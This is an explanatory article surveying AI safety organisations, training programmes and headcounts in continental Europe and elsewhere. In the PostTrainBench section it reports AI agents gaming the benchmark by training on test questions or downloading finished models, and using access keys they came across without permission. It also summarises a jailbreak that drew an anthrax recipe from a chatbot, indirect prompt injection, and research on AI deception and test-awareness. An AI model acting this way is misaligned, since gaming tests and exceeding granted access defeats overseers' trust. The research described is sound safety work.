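# AI safety organizations and communities in Europe and beyond the Bay Area and London

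## The AI safety field and its main hubs

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially the most advanced ones. People in the field worry about misuse, such as a chatbot giving a stranger working instructions for a weapon, and about systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. The field is small, with the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025 by the usual estimate. Most of them lived in the San Francisco Bay Area or in London and the nearby university towns of Oxford and Cambridge. Since the mid-2010s, others have set up research groups, courses and policy organisations in continental Europe, East Asia, Australia, New Zealand, India, Africa and Latin America, many with only a handful of staff.

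### What the work consists of

Technical research is the part of AI safety that most resembles ordinary computer science. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a system behave as its developers intend, and control researchers look for ways to oversee it and limit the damage if alignment has partly failed.

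Evaluation means testing what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, opens with four specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

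Policy researchers study what governments and companies should do about such results. In 2025, GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, studied questions such as which AI capabilities experts believe would really raise biological risks, and why American firms are building more and more data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Advocates such as Pause AI press politicians and the public for limits on the technology. Field-building brings newcomers into the field through courses, events, shared offices and fellowships. A fellowship is a paid, time-limited research placement, usually with a mentor. MATS, which started in Berkeley in 2021, is among the best known.

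Some of these people work on safety teams at AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others work for non-profits funded by donations, such as Redwood Research and the testing organisation METR, both in Berkeley, or in university groups of perhaps three to fifteen people around one professor. Since 2023 governments have also employed them through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

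### How the Bay Area and London became hubs

The field's oldest organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in Georgia in 2000 under another name and later moved to the Bay Area to be closer to its donors. It came to specialise in the theory of how to control a machine smarter than people. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, also moved to the area, from New York to San Francisco, and its search for larger causes grew into Open Philanthropy. Many followers of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, lived around these organisations. So did many readers of LessWrong, a web forum where people argued about the dangers of advanced AI long before the subject was respectable.

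The donors and the AI industry were both in the Bay Area. Google and Meta had their main research staff there, Stanford and Berkeley trained the students, and OpenAI and Anthropic later opened in San Francisco. According to an older Brookings analysis, *Five charts that reveal the geography of the AI economy*, the Bay Area and 13 other metropolitan areas accounted for over half of AI activity in the United States, measured by indicators such as patents, conference papers and job postings. The region would probably have become the centre of AI safety even if the early institutes had been based elsewhere. It then offered what economists call agglomeration benefits, because researchers could change employers without moving house and founders could find staff, donors and office space within a few miles.

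London became a hub first through universities and then through government. Philosophers at Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 (it closed in 2024), DeepMind started in London in 2010, and academics at Cambridge founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. GovAI followed in 2018, and the research companies Conjecture and Apollo Research in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to Downing Street. According to an article in The Star, he later said the pace of development had surprised even them. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, he announced a permanent institute to replace it.

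Bletchley hosted the first global AI summit, followed by Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The next is planned for Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026).

The forum post *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* points to the distinct identities and priorities of the British and Californian communities in arguing that too much concentration breeds groupthink. Others in the field think closeness is worth that risk.

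### The UK AI Security Institute

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed bodies similar to Britain's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The British institute is the natural one to compare the others with.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026, so that figure is best treated as a minimum. The institute's budget is £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at the Star's exchange rate, compared with about $10 million for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Staff have priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion and see leading models before release.

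The press reports larger sums, which do not all measure the same thing. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, says the government granted £240 million in 2025, while The Star gives total backing as £360 million. Both are multi-year commitments or close to it, so only the annual figure allows a fair comparison with other countries. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published in late October, promises an additional £120 million but does not say how many years it covers.

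The AI Security Institute spends part of its money on outside researchers, whom it and its partners fund through the Alignment Project. By February 2026, the institute put the project's total funding at £27 million, which alone is more than twice the yearly budget of the American agency.

The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which says the institute's staff have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. They found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. But it has no regulatory power, so companies choose whether to fix the faults it finds. Its researchers do not learn how companies train their models, and they share much of their own work only with certain agencies and firms.

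The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Policy and operations jobs fall under civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status, or one of a few other qualifications. An Indian, Nigerian or Australian policy analyst therefore meets the nationality rule, while a German or Japanese one who has never lived in Britain usually does not.

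Some posts also require security vetting. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. Someone new to the UK can therefore join a research team but may wait years before doing work that needs clearance. Staff work in central London or in government offices in six other British cities, and only occasionally work remotely from abroad. Those below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, which is a good salary in British government but a small fraction of what some of them turned down at AI companies.

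### Counting the people

The figure of 1,100 comes from a forum post by Stephen McAleese, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He counted full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time workers count as one. In 2022 he had estimated 300 FTE in technical research and 100 in everything else. By September 2025, his estimates were about 600 in technical research and 500 in everything else.

He searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He then checked the organisations' websites for their staff and publications, and guessed how many of the staff worked on safety. This gave him 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTE, and 49 others with 500. Curves he fitted to the founding dates and staff numbers suggested that technical staff grew by about 21% a year, and staff in policy, advocacy and related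 work by about 30%.

Those growth rates do not fully explain the reported rise from 400 to 1,100. Counting back from 500 at 30% a year gives roughly 230 non-technical workers in 2022, more than twice his estimate at the time, so much of the apparent fivefold rise in policy and advocacy staff must come from a longer list of organisations. The same calculation for technical staff gives about 340, close to the estimate of 300.

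Readers with inside knowledge of the organisations thought some entries were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley thought his centre had about 18 technical FTE, where McAleese listed 10. His more serious objection was that the list covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and so misses academics who do the same work under another label. He added that Chinese institutes were an obvious gap. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, however, guessed that only about a quarter of the 25 FTE listed for it worked on the risks of transformative AI. Overall, the list probably undercounts, since even the UK institute, a highly visible AI safety employer, has only 75 FTE across the two lists.

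The omissions affect small groups far from the hubs most. Such a search finds organisations with websites, preferably in English, that use the expected words. It misses a reading group in a university department, or a project that three volunteers run in the evenings, whose staff count might round to zero even if it were found. One commenter named several organisations that McAleese had never come across. His lists include the European AI Office in Brussels with 50 FTE, a tenth of the non-technical total, along with SaferAI in Paris (14), the Simon Institute in Geneva (10), LawZero in Montreal (10) and a few groups in Beijing. They include no recognisably Indian, African or Latin American organisation.

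Olson (2026) gives a rougher estimate still in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluding that the people who work on safety at AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That means a few hundred people, excluding those in governments, universities and most non-profits.

### Counting the papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University in Washington that tracks scientific publishing, offers a very different map. It trained a machine-learning model to find safety papers in a database of hundreds of millions of articles, then sorted the papers by the countries where their authors work. The data now cover 2019 to 2024.

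| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Papers among the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | outside top ten |
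| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | outside top ten |
| Singapore | outside top ten | not given | 165 |
| South Korea | outside top ten | not given | 99 |

The figures are from ETO's *AI safety*. The last column covers the most-cited 10% of each year's papers, which changes the ranking. Nearly one in five Australian papers is in that group, compared with about one in 23 Indian papers. Singapore ranks seventh on this measure, though it is outside the top ten by total papers.

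ETO uses a far broader notion of safety than McAleese does. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, prominent themes include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, and the car-parts maker Bosch is among the ten most prolific companies. The classifier makes mistakes, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, and it covers only papers with English titles and abstracts, which excludes some Chinese work in particular.

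The American share of safety papers fell from 40% in the edition covering 2017–2022 to 30% in the 2018–2023 edition and 21% in the 2019–2024 edition, while China's stayed at 12%. American output still rose by two-thirds over the latest period, so the lower share may overstate any loss of influence. Some of the fall may also come from changes to the author-affiliation data and the classification of research fields, which ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes.

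Paper counts show where academics publish on safety-related topics, but they miss unpublished company research and people who test models for a government, draft policy or run fellowships. Staff counts include those people but miss doctoral students who write about robustness at universities with no safety group. India ranks fifth in the world by paper count but does not appear in the staff count. Six employers that began in Britain (the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, GovAI, the Leverhulme Centre, Apollo Research and the Ada Lovelace Institute) account for 214 FTE in McAleese's lists, about a fifth of the total. Germany published more safety papers than Britain, but its employers barely appear in those lists.

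## Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Central Europe: from student groups to research labs, 2015–2026

In the mid-2010s, people in continental Europe who worried about advanced AI mostly met through effective altruism chapters run by students and young professionals in cities such as Geneva, Zurich, Berlin and Prague. The chapters could offer almost no paid work on the subject, so some of their most committed members left for Oxford, London or Berkeley. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which grew out of the Swiss movement, moved to Berlin and later to London.

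Much of the discussion still took place at effective altruism groups and conferences in 2025, according to *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, a forum post by an organiser in Zurich. The organiser thought this was a handicap because an effective altruism conference is hard to advertise to outsiders as an AI safety conference, and a chapter that talks about little except AI may drive away members who care more about other causes. The post recommends separate AI safety groups that start in single cities and then join into national and later international organisations. By 2025, a number of people in the region already worked on AI safety professionally, and many had entered the field another way.

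### Germany

Tübingen, a small university city in south-west Germany, has several technical safety groups. They belong to the ELLIS Institute, part of a European network of machine-learning laboratories, and to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Jonas Geiping leads one on safety and efficiency. According to TWIML's *Jonas Geiping*, he studies how attackers manipulate models, for instance by slipping harmful examples into the training data or wording requests to get past safeguards.

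Two more groups opened in Tübingen in the autumn of 2025, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. Sahar Abdelnabi came from Microsoft Research in Cambridge to start COMPASS, which works on making AI agents safe, particularly when several of them cooperate. One of her earlier papers was the first to identify indirect prompt injection, in which an AI assistant obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email it reads.

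Maksym Andriushchenko started the AI Safety and Alignment group. He received his doctorate in 2024 from EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, and has worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British institute. The clearest link between his group and effective altruism is an Open Philanthropy fellowship that helped pay for his doctorate. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists four doctoral students in the group.

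In March 2026 one of those students, Ben Rank, and his colleagues published *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems can do part of an AI researcher's job. A newly trained language model only continues text. Post-training, the next stage, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* had AI agents do this work alone. The agents could write and run code and search the web. For each attempt, an agent received a small model that had not been post-trained, one benchmark on which to improve it, and ten hours on a single high-end Nvidia chip, but no training data or starter code. Four models and seven benchmarks, from school arithmetic to health advice, made 28 combinations, and the leading agents attempted each one three times.

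Rank and colleagues compared the results with those of the finished versions that the models' makers had released. They averaged the seven benchmarks, weighting each by 1 / (finished model's score − untreated model's score), so a benchmark on which even professional post-training gains little counts for more. The untreated models averaged 7.5% and the finished ones 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, reached 23.2%.

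The agents did best on narrow tasks. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, which means writing commands that other software can execute. Google's own finished version scored 67%, but it had to perform well on a wide range of tasks. On competition mathematics, Opus 4.6 reached only 5%, compared with 29% for the finished models.

The headline score somewhat overstates what the agents achieved. The untreated models scored 18.1% without further training when the researchers showed them a few worked examples and dropped the chat format, so about two-thirds of the best agent's apparent gain was available with almost no effort. Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of making one, or using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. A second AI model checked for the first two kinds of cheating,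 and any agent it caught received the untreated model's score.

Agents have improved since. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8% for the finished model, though these figures are not comparable with averages over all four. Other researchers have built systems specifically to do better on the test, including DataMaster, AutoTrainess and ANDES. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes all three and adds a method for mass-producing practice tasks. Rank and colleagues hoped to track how far AI can automate AI research and to study the risks, but they have also given people who want to speed up that automation a target to train for.

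A university could afford the work, since a full round of 28 attempts with Opus 4.6 cost $600–750 in model fees and up to $840 in chip rental.

Thilo Hagendorff leads a safety group at the University of Stuttgart. In February 2026 he received funding from two American philanthropies, Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences (University of Stuttgart, *IRIS3D Group Leader, Dr. Hagendorff, Receives Funding for Research on AI Safety*, 2026). He is using it to study deception by AI agents and whether models can tell when they are being tested, an ability that could make a dangerous model look safe.

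Policy work in Berlin is smaller in scale. Daniel Privitera founded the KIRA Center, a think tank on the effects of advanced AI, and it joined the German parliament's lobby register in January 2024. Its entry for 2025, in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 2.25 full-time equivalents in lobbying and donations of €170,001–180,000. Those donations would barely cover one of the best-paid technical posts at the British institute. The GTR Foundation gave roughly two-thirds of the money, and KIRA received no public grant above €10,000.

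KIRA, though small, campaigned for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, which the original draft did not, and then for the German government to back the compromise that included them. According to AIDAQ's page on him, KIRA's founder, Daniel Privitera, was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and is a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Andriushchenko led a chapter of the 2026 edition.

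### Switzerland

Switzerland has the clearest case of a local chapter that became an employer. EA Geneva grew into a national organisation, EA Switzerland, which now has offices in Zurich. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, both previously active in the Geneva group, founded the Simon Institute in 2021 to help diplomats and United Nations officials deal with long-term risks, including from AI. By Stephen McAleese's count, the institute's staff in 2025 was more than four times the size of KIRA's lobbying team. Another Swiss think tank, Pour Demain, works on AI policy at home and in Brussels.

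The technical work came from ordinary university laboratories. At EPFL, Nicolas Flammarion supervised Andriushchenko's doctorate. At ETH Zurich, Florian Tramèr's group studies the security of machine-learning systems. The group helped build AgentDojo, which tests whether an AI agent can do office tasks such as handling email without following the kind of hidden instructions that Abdelnabi had described. Such problems interest security researchers whether or not they worry about catastrophe, which helps explain why computer science departments took up this work without an effective altruism chapter to promote it.

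### The Netherlands

The best-known Dutch organisation is PauseAI, a protest movement. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur who had co-founded a platform for online democracy, put his job on hold and founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. He had been reading about AI safety for several years, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. PauseAI aims to stop the development of frontier models until their developers can prove them safe and keep them under democratic control. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and its *About Us* page lists later ones at the Bletchley summit and, in February 2024, at OpenAI's headquarters. The movement now has volunteers and national chapters in many countries.

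Anyone can join PauseAI, so it has little control over who takes part. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that the 20-year-old suspect had been active on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Otto Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in 2021. It takes a quieter approach, trying to get the risk of human extinction into newspapers and public debate. Campaigners elsewhere have treated both Dutch groups as a source of advice. When a Bulgarian organiser asked online for help with billboard slogans, for example, another user suggested contacting Meindertsma and the Observatory.

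### Prague

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague is closer to the effective altruism chapters than the German laboratories are. Jan Kulveit, a physicist, helped build the Czech effective altruism association, then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford before returning to Prague to co-found ACS in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an American philanthropic fund, was among the group's early backers. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, published by the Center for Theoretical Studies, the part of the university that houses ACS, names six researchers.

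The group studies what happens when many AI systems and many people interact, because its members think a society could go wrong even if each system in it behaved tolerably well. Their most widely discussed result, from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), concerns a small version of this problem. The team asked language models and people to choose between comparable consumer products, research papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models picked the item with the machine-written description more often than people did.

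Human judges are essential to the design because, if machine prose were simply better, people should choose it about as often as models do. The gap between their choices suggests a bias, but a preference test cannot rule out that models could be responding to some real merit that people overlook.

The comparison would also mean little if the human writing had been poor. In *Reply to Yu et al*, a response to a published comment on the paper, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the human texts came from shopping websites, published abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries, and that experts typically write the first two.

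The original team worried that AI assistants might one day choose suppliers or screen academic submissions, and that people who write without AI would lose out. A later analysis of the experiment, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference among models for their own writing, so they seem to favor machine-written text in general. People whose writing is judged by a model may therefore benefit about as much from any good chatbot, whichever company's model does the judging.

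### Bulgaria and Hungary

Aleksandar Angelov launched AI Safety Bulgaria on 1 March 2024, when interest in AI was growing quickly in the country. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, had released a Bulgarian language model, and Burgas was about to host the first International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence. In *Announcing AI Safety Bulgaria*, Angelov complained that safety was often overlooked amid this growth, and promised courses, community events and advocacy.

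A few volunteers first ran online courses for the whole country, then began building an in-person network in Sofia around mid-2025. This reverses the order the Zurich organiser recommends, but it makes sense in a small country where no single city may have enough interested people to fill a room.

The Budapest AI Safety Group offers Hungarian students and professionals courses, hackathons and free individual mentoring. Groups like this one can now leave much of the administration to AI Safety Collab, which handles applications and runs the programme's systems centrally. Local volunteers then mainly have to look after their participants (*AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter local organizer sign ups open*).

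### State institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Germany endorsed a statement of intent to support AI safety institutes, but it did not create one for another two years. KIRA, which was among those pressing for a German institute, claimed in a March 2025 article that Britain had become the third most important power in global AI policy, after the United States and China, partly because of its institute. KIRA sent its case to the Chancellery and three ministries. It wanted a scientific body without regulatory powers, set up as a federally owned company that could pay more than the usual public-sector rates.

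Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an AI safety and security institute, and the government announced it on 31 August. Wählisch (2026) writes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that wider public attention came with a debate over whether attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the German financial system. The institute began as a virtual organisation that draws on the existing resources of the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) made it sound more substantial than it was by announcing that it had "officially opened its doors".

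This arrangement may make it harder for the institute to get access to unreleased models. The Federal Network Agency is also the central authority for enforcing the AI Act in Germany, so a company that voluntarily shows the institute a model's weaknesses may fear that the agency will use the information against it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute pass only general findings to the two agencies and keep what it learns about particular developers to itself.

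The other difficulty is pay, because German law normally forbids bodies that depend on federal money to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues favour a government-owned company exempt from this rule, modelled on the federal innovation agency SPRIND, as KIRA also proposed. Most proposals put the budget at €60–75 million a year, about the same as the British one. In July 2026 the government said it could not yet give details of the long-term legal form. It has not chosen a permanent location either, and Saarland still hopes it will be Saarbrücken.

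KIRA can claim one success, since the government has said explicitly that the institute will have no regulatory role. But industry associations wanted this too, so it is hard to say how much difference KIRA's two or three lobbyists made.

Neither Switzerland nor the Netherlands signed the Seoul statement, although the EU's signature covered the Netherlands indirectly. In 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and otherwise to legislate mostly sector by sector. The Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, a regulatory role distinct from testing frontier models.

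### Three routes to an organisation

Universities have produced most of the visible paid jobs in technical safety. A research group leader gets a salary, computers and the right to take on doctoral students, who in Germany are usually paid employees. Becoming a group leader takes years, and Andriushchenko needed a doctorate and a postdoctoral post before he could hire anyone. A group like his also depends heavily on its leader staying. He has to publish work that other computer scientists respect, which favors benchmarks and attacks on models over political advice.

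A think tank can start with two people and a bank account. KIRA has paid for a few jobs this way and the Simon Institute for about ten, but KIRA's accounts show how vulnerable such an organization is to losing a single donor.

The volunteer course is the cheapest of the three, but there is little sign that it has led to paid jobs in this region yet. The Zurich organiser values it partly as a test, because if nobody comes to a local group, founding a national organisation would probably be a waste of effort. Small sums might take it further. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, gives its local student groups about $1,000 a year each in basic funding, and the post presents this as a model for AI safety. However, its best example of students who turned professional comes from France, where the safety centre CeSIA grew out of a network at the elite écoles normales supérieures.

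Volunteer-run courses in cities such as Sofia or Budapest can also train people who then find jobs elsewhere, a contribution that staff counts would not reflect. To find those jobs, people need contacts outside their own country. The Zurich organiser, for example, met Angelov at a short training camp in Italy. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) tries to make such connections across the continent, but the organiser thinks it has too little money and too few strong national groups behind it to do this at the scale needed.

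## Training programmes and networks across Europe, 2018–2026

A newcomer in a European city with no AI safety employer usually starts with an online course of reading and discussion, which takes two or three hours a week for about eight weeks. If the city has a local group, its members may take the course together and meet in person. Those who want to go further can apply for an intensive camp of about a week, where they live and study with some 20 others. After that they might join a mentored project for about three months, which gives them something to show employers. A good project also helps with applications to a full-time fellowship such as MATS, or one of the newer ones in Brussels, Cape Town or Buenos Aires. Fellows may then find a first job through their mentors or other people they meet there.

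Some people take the steps out of order. In *Experience Report*, an Indian project manager living in Germany describes having no background in machine learning and knowing AI safety mostly from books, articles and podcasts. The manager went straight to a governance camp in Lyon after finding it through a job board run by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation.

Admission gets more selective at later stages of training. A German course accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024, while the ML4Good camps take about one in seven. MATS takes about one in 18, with some 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026). A language model screened and scored the applications, and about 600 applicants went on to individual mentors, who made the final choice.

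### Online courses run with local groups

AI Safety Collab, a project of ENAIS, gives local groups a common course to offer. The course lasts eight weeks, with an optional four-week project afterwards (AI Safety Collab, 2025). The technical track uses the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French safety centre CeSIA, and the governance track uses material from BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs online AI safety courses.

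AIS Collab Germany published figures for two early rounds. In winter 2023, 118 people applied, 63 came to at least one session and 30 finished. Attendance fell from about 90% at the start to about 40% by the eighth week. In summer 2024, 83 people applied, 60 came at least once and 38 finished. Those 38 were 63% of the people who came, the same completion rate that AI Safety Collab later advertised, but only 46% of those who applied. Fewer than five people submitted a project in the winter round, and two did in the summer round.

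About half of the winter participants who answered a survey, and a quarter of the summer ones, said they would not have engaged with AI safety without the course. Around a quarter of respondents in each round were interested in a career in the field. But only about 18 people replied in the winter and eight in the summer, and those who had dropped out probably had the least reason to reply. The organisers recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which could show whether the interest lasted.

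The course takes only nine or ten hours of volunteers' and organisers' time for each person who finishes. By 2025 it had also expanded beyond Germany. That year 372 people applied and the organisers assigned 236 of them to groups. The largest contingent, 32 people, lived in London, while 15 lived in Paris, 12 in Berlin and 9 in Bengaluru.

### ML4Good

ML4Good began in France in 2022, when its founder tried hackathons, talks, online courses and a bootcamp to see which would get people to commit to AI safety full-time. Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time employees, said the bootcamp had proved the most cost-effective, but gave no figures. The people behind the bootcamp later created CeSIA, which reported that by late 2024 the bootcamp had been repeated more than ten times in Europe and beyond, sometimes with funding from the EU's Erasmus+ programme. ML4Good then became a separate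 organisation.

The first camps lasted ten days and the current ones last eight. The technical track involves a lot of programming, and its teachers adapted some material from ARENA, a more demanding technical course. It also covers governance so that engineers can make an informed choice about what to work on. When Oliveira described the newer governance track, its curriculum was still in progress. About 40% came from the technical track, and it included workshops on talking to lawmakers and the public. Participants prepare for 10 to 20 hours before they arrive. The days are long. A participant in the March 2024 camp in Britain recommends it in *Experience Report—ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp*, but found the later sessions less productive and advised keeping a day or two free afterwards to recover.

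A typical camp receives 130 to 150 applications. The staff interview about 40 applicants for 15 minutes each and accept 20. They care most about motivation, and they added the interviews because applicants could now use language models to write convincing statements of it. An applicant's plans for what to do next count for more than technical skill.

An ML4Good camp costs about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 per participant, mostly for teachers and the venue. The cheapest cost €22,000. Oliveira said ML4Good was running 12 camps that year, enough for about 240 people. ML4Good (2026) announced four more for September and October 2026, three in France and one in Britain. Teaching, food and accommodation are free, and participants pay for their own travel unless they need help.

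Participants rate the camps above nine out of ten when asked whether they would recommend them. CeSIA credits the July 2024 camp in Brazil with creating or reviving four local groups in Latin America. ML4Good says alumni have gone on to the British institute, the European Commission, MATS and several non-profits, but does not say how many.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp started in 2018 and offers mentored projects. It now takes place online, and its 11th edition was scheduled for January to April 2026. It has no set curriculum. Project leads with research experience propose projects, the organisers help them develop workable plans, and each lead then chooses a team from the applicants.

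AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* describes projects on alignment theory, legal regulation and campaigns to slow AI down. One reader thought this range made the camp harder to fund, since a donor might want to support only research or only advocacy. The organisers later explained that dividing the budget by subject is awkward because more than half their time goes on communications and logistics for the whole camp.

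The ninth camp had 159 participants and two staff. For the tenth, the organisers gave priority for stipends to project leads and to team members in low-income countries, and had no money for the others. For the eleventh, they wanted $40,000 to run 25 projects, on top of at least $21,000 left over from earlier camps. With $300,000, they could run 40 projects and pay stipends of $1,500 to each project lead and $1,000 to each team member who needed one.

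The camp's organisers list among its alumni two founders of ACS, the Prague research group, a founder of the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, and two founders and four employees of Apollo Research in London. Projects that started at the camp later received $1.4 million in grants, of which $594,000 went to one project on policy for high-risk AI. The organisers also count alumni at OpenAI and other AI companies, although they consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and have serious doubts about jobs at the other companies.

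### How much difference a programme makes

Suppose a camp picks 20 people from 140 applicants, and two years later eight of them work in AI safety. The organisers can truthfully report that 40% of their alumni work in the field. But they chose people who had already taken a course, wanted to change career and had a sensible plan for it. If six of the eight would have found such jobs anyway, the camp added two people, or 10 percentage points. If the camp cost €30,000, that is €15,000 per additional worker, four times the €3,750 per alumnus working in the field. If all eight would have found such jobs anyway, the camp added nobody, but the reported figure would still be 40%.

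*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by the consultancy Arb Research, shows how much the share of participants working on AI safety can differ from the share who started because of the camp. Its survey received replies from 24 participants, about a tenth of everyone who had attended by then. Of these, 17 (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Four thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp made no difference to anyone who did not reply, the four would represent 1.6% of all participants.

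Arb also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Not counting their camp projects, 21 of them published their first work related to AI or AI safety after the camp. Arb excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. It estimated an effect of 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

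Arb judged each person individually instead of using a comparison group, so it could have overestimated or underestimated the camp's effect. Some of the eight might have entered the field without the camp. However, the method would not count an experienced AI researcher whom the camp persuaded to switch, or someone who took up policy or advocacy and published nothing. Arb's independence is also open to doubt, since the camp's organisers commissioned the work and list Arb's two founders as alumni.

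Arb divided the camp's proposed budget by the number of additional researchers and estimated a cost of $12,000–30,000 each, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. It estimated that a year's grant for someone training to do safety research averaged $53,000. The real difference is probably smaller, because the camp's figure excludes the time of the participants, most of whom worked for little or no pay.

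A better test would compare applicants whom a programme narrowly admitted with those it narrowly rejected. The two groups should be much alike, so a difference in their later careers would mostly reflect the programme. Neither Arb nor the German organisers had such a comparison group, and the MATS survey covered only alumni. MATS would be well placed to run this test because its mentors rank their applicants and keep waiting lists.

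ML4Good is small enough that this comparison would take years. With five people on each side of the admission line at each of 12 camps a year, it would have 60 in each group after a year. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 30% one with the usual statistical confidence takes about 350 in each group, or nearly six years of camps. Including everyone it interviewed would shorten this to about a year and a half, but the people it accepted would then be noticeably stronger than those it rejected. Some of the rejected applicants would also get into other programmes, so the comparison would measure what ML4Good adds over the alternatives rather than over no programme.

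Even a perfect comparison would miss the effect on other job seekers. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills add to what the field can do, but a better CV or reference may mainly decide which of two capable people gets a job that somebody would have filled anyway. This matters more if jobs are now the bottleneck, and AI Safety Camp's organisers say the shortage has moved from trained newcomers to money for salaries and people who can run organisations.

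The MATS survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. In the cohorts it analysed, 83–100% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but some cohorts had only four or six respondents, and the accompanying summary gives a lower range of 50–80% or more. An earlier alumni survey, in 2024, found that 54% had applied for a job and passed the first round of interviews. Some alumni in that survey were working on making AI more capable, including on Anthropic's pretraining team, so not all of their jobs were in AI safety.

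### ENAIS and the plan for a European network

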